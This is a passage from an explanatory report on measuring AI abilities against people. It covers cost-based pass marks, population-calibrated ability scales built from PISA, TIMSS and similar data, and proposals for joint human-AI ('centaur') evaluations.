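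A predictor this accurate can make a system worth using when it would otherwise fail a cost-based bar. Suppose a model can solve 700 of 1,000 tasks, and an error loses nine times what a correct result gains, which puts the bar at 90%. Using the model on all 1,000 tasks gains 700 and loses 2,700. Now suppose a predictor is right about 880 of the tasks. It forecasts success on 700, of which the model solves 640. Using the model on only those 700 gains 640 and loses 540. The success rate rises from 70% to 91%, just above the bar, and people can do the other 300 tasks.

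An employer could also set a pass mark directly from the scales, by rating the demands of a job's tasks and requiring a system to meet them. The pass mark would then be based on the work, as in criterion-referenced testing. But a system whose ability exactly equals a task's demand succeeds only half the time, so the employer would have to require a margin above it. The scales also depend on judgment. In the supplement to the *Nature* version, Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that every way of dividing up abilities reflects a culture.

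### From levels to the world's population

A level of 3 for logical reasoning doesn't tell a reader how many people could reach it. Romero and colleagues want to add this information with their logarithmic scale, which puts an item that 1% of people can solve at level 2 when the base is 10. In general, if *p* is the share of the world's population that would solve an item and *B* is the base, the item's level is

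L = −log_B(p)

The rule of thumb in the original version of ADeLe puts each item half a level higher.

Nobody has given these tests to a representative sample of humanity, so Romero and colleagues started from five sets of published results.

| Source | Content | Who took it |
|---|---|---|
| PISA | Reading, mathematics, science | 15-year-olds in 57 countries |
| TIMSS | Mathematics, science | Pupils aged about 9 to 14, in dozens of countries |
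| ICAR | Number series, verbal reasoning | Mostly young volunteers, many of them American students |
| UK Biobank | Timed reasoning questions | 168,415 British adults aged 40 to 69 at recruitment |
| ReliabilityBench | Sums, anagrams, geography, science and other short tasks | 189 residents of Britain and the United States |

They then asked language models to estimate how everyone else would do. For example, 19% of pupils in the PISA sample solved a problem about walking speed. The researchers gave a model the problem, this figure and a description of the pupils, and asked what share of the world's population would succeed, allowing for age, schooling, forgetting and health.

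The estimates suggested that different abilities need different bases. On the ADeLe scale for knowledge, each extra level divides the number of people who succeed by about 5, compared with only 1.6 for comprehension and expression. Going from level 1 to level 4 therefore makes success about 130 times rarer for knowledge, but only about 4 times rarer for comprehension. A system can have the same score on both of the original scales and still compare very differently with people on each ability.

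Romero and colleagues conclude that, after this correction, current AI systems rank higher against people in knowledge than in their other abilities. This fits the uneven profiles seen in other tests. But the direct support is limited, because they publish the new bases but not the AI systems' levels on the corrected scales. Some of the bases are also uncertain. For modelling other minds, items with higher ratings appeared to be easier for people, which Romero and colleagues attribute to having too few examples.

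The language models' estimates are the weakest part of the method. Romero and colleagues checked them on groups with known results. They gave a model the success rate of one subgroup, such as younger people, and asked it to estimate the rate for the whole sample. On ICAR, the average error was 3 to 4 percentage points, compared with about 7 for assuming that the whole sample did as well as the subgroup.

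On TIMSS, the models' estimates had errors of 12 to 16 points and correlations of 0.53 to 0.71 with the true rates. The unadjusted subgroup rates had an average error of 13 points and an average correlation of 0.83. These averages cover results for separate countries, so the comparison is rough, but the language models seem to have made the ordering of the questions worse. The correlation was about 0.59 for a cluster of countries that included the United States and England, and about 0.02 for another that included Singapore, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia.

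An error of 12 percentage points matters most for the difficult items that define the upper levels. If a model estimates that 15% of people can solve an item and the truth is 3%, the item is placed at level 0.8 when it should be at 1.5. No one can measure the error for the whole world, because no one knows what share of people worldwide can solve each item. The method may be good enough to show that an AI system is stronger in knowledge than in practical ability, but a pass mark of exactly 2 would imply far more precision than the estimates have.

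Romero and colleagues warn that "human-level" may be easier to reach when the reference group is the whole world's population, which includes babies and people with dementia, than when it is healthy, educated adults. Burnell and colleagues' sample excludes babies and many of the least educated adults. The same system could therefore be above the median of one group and below the median of the other.

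### Testing people and AI together

All these methods test the AI system by itself, although many people will use it as an assistant. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how much more a person achieves with the system than without it. Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *Position: AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, call such tests *centaur evaluations*.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest starting with real problems from open-source software projects. Some participants would work alone, some alongside an AI system, and some would take turns with it. The system would also attempt the problems by itself. Researchers would record the number of problems solved in each arrangement, the time taken, and how often people were right to accept or reject the system's suggestions. They would also test whether people had become better or worse at working unaided.

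Such a test can reveal failures that standalone scores would not show. In the Oxford trial, for example, members of the public who consulted language models identified a relevant condition far less often than the models did alone. Kulveit and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Bansal and others that found the most accurate AI system is not always the best partner, because people may find it harder to predict when a more complex system will be wrong.

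A joint test still needs a pass mark. Suppose a person succeeds 80% of the time, the system 85%, and the two together 83%. The system passes if the pair only has to beat the person working alone, but fails if the pair has to beat the better of the two. A company that cared only about the success rate would let the system work by itself. If an error does nine times as much harm as a success does good, all three arrangements do more harm than good on average, so none is good enough.

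The choice of people matters here too. Kulveit and colleagues think skill at working with AI is a particularly important source of variation, since a practised user may get much more out of a system than a beginner. They admit that joint tests are slower, more expensive and harder to repeat than ordinary benchmarks. They suggest using AI models that imitate human users for early trials, though current ones probably show too little of people's fatigue, bias and variety to replace real participants.

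Part of their case is that tests of AI working alone encourage companies to build replacements for workers, while joint tests would encourage them to build better assistants. This could be a good reason to publish more joint results, but it doesn't make a standalone score a less accurate measure of what a system can do alone.

Kulveit and colleagues accept that standalone tests remain necessary. They would use these tests for quick screening and keep full trials with people mainly for systems close to release. A self-driving car needs thorough testing by itself because its passenger may be asleep. Misuse calls for both standalone and joint tests. The laboratory trial with novices was in effect a joint test, but an AI agent may be able to carry out an attack without a human partner.

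A joint score also depends on how carefully the person checks the system's work. Suppose a system is right 70% of the time and a careful colleague catches five out of every six mistakes. Together they are right 95% of the time, which meets the 90% threshold for invoices. If the colleague takes on more work and catches only half of the mistakes, the success rate falls to 85%. An employer who knew only the joint score would not know that the system alone was wrong 30% of the time.
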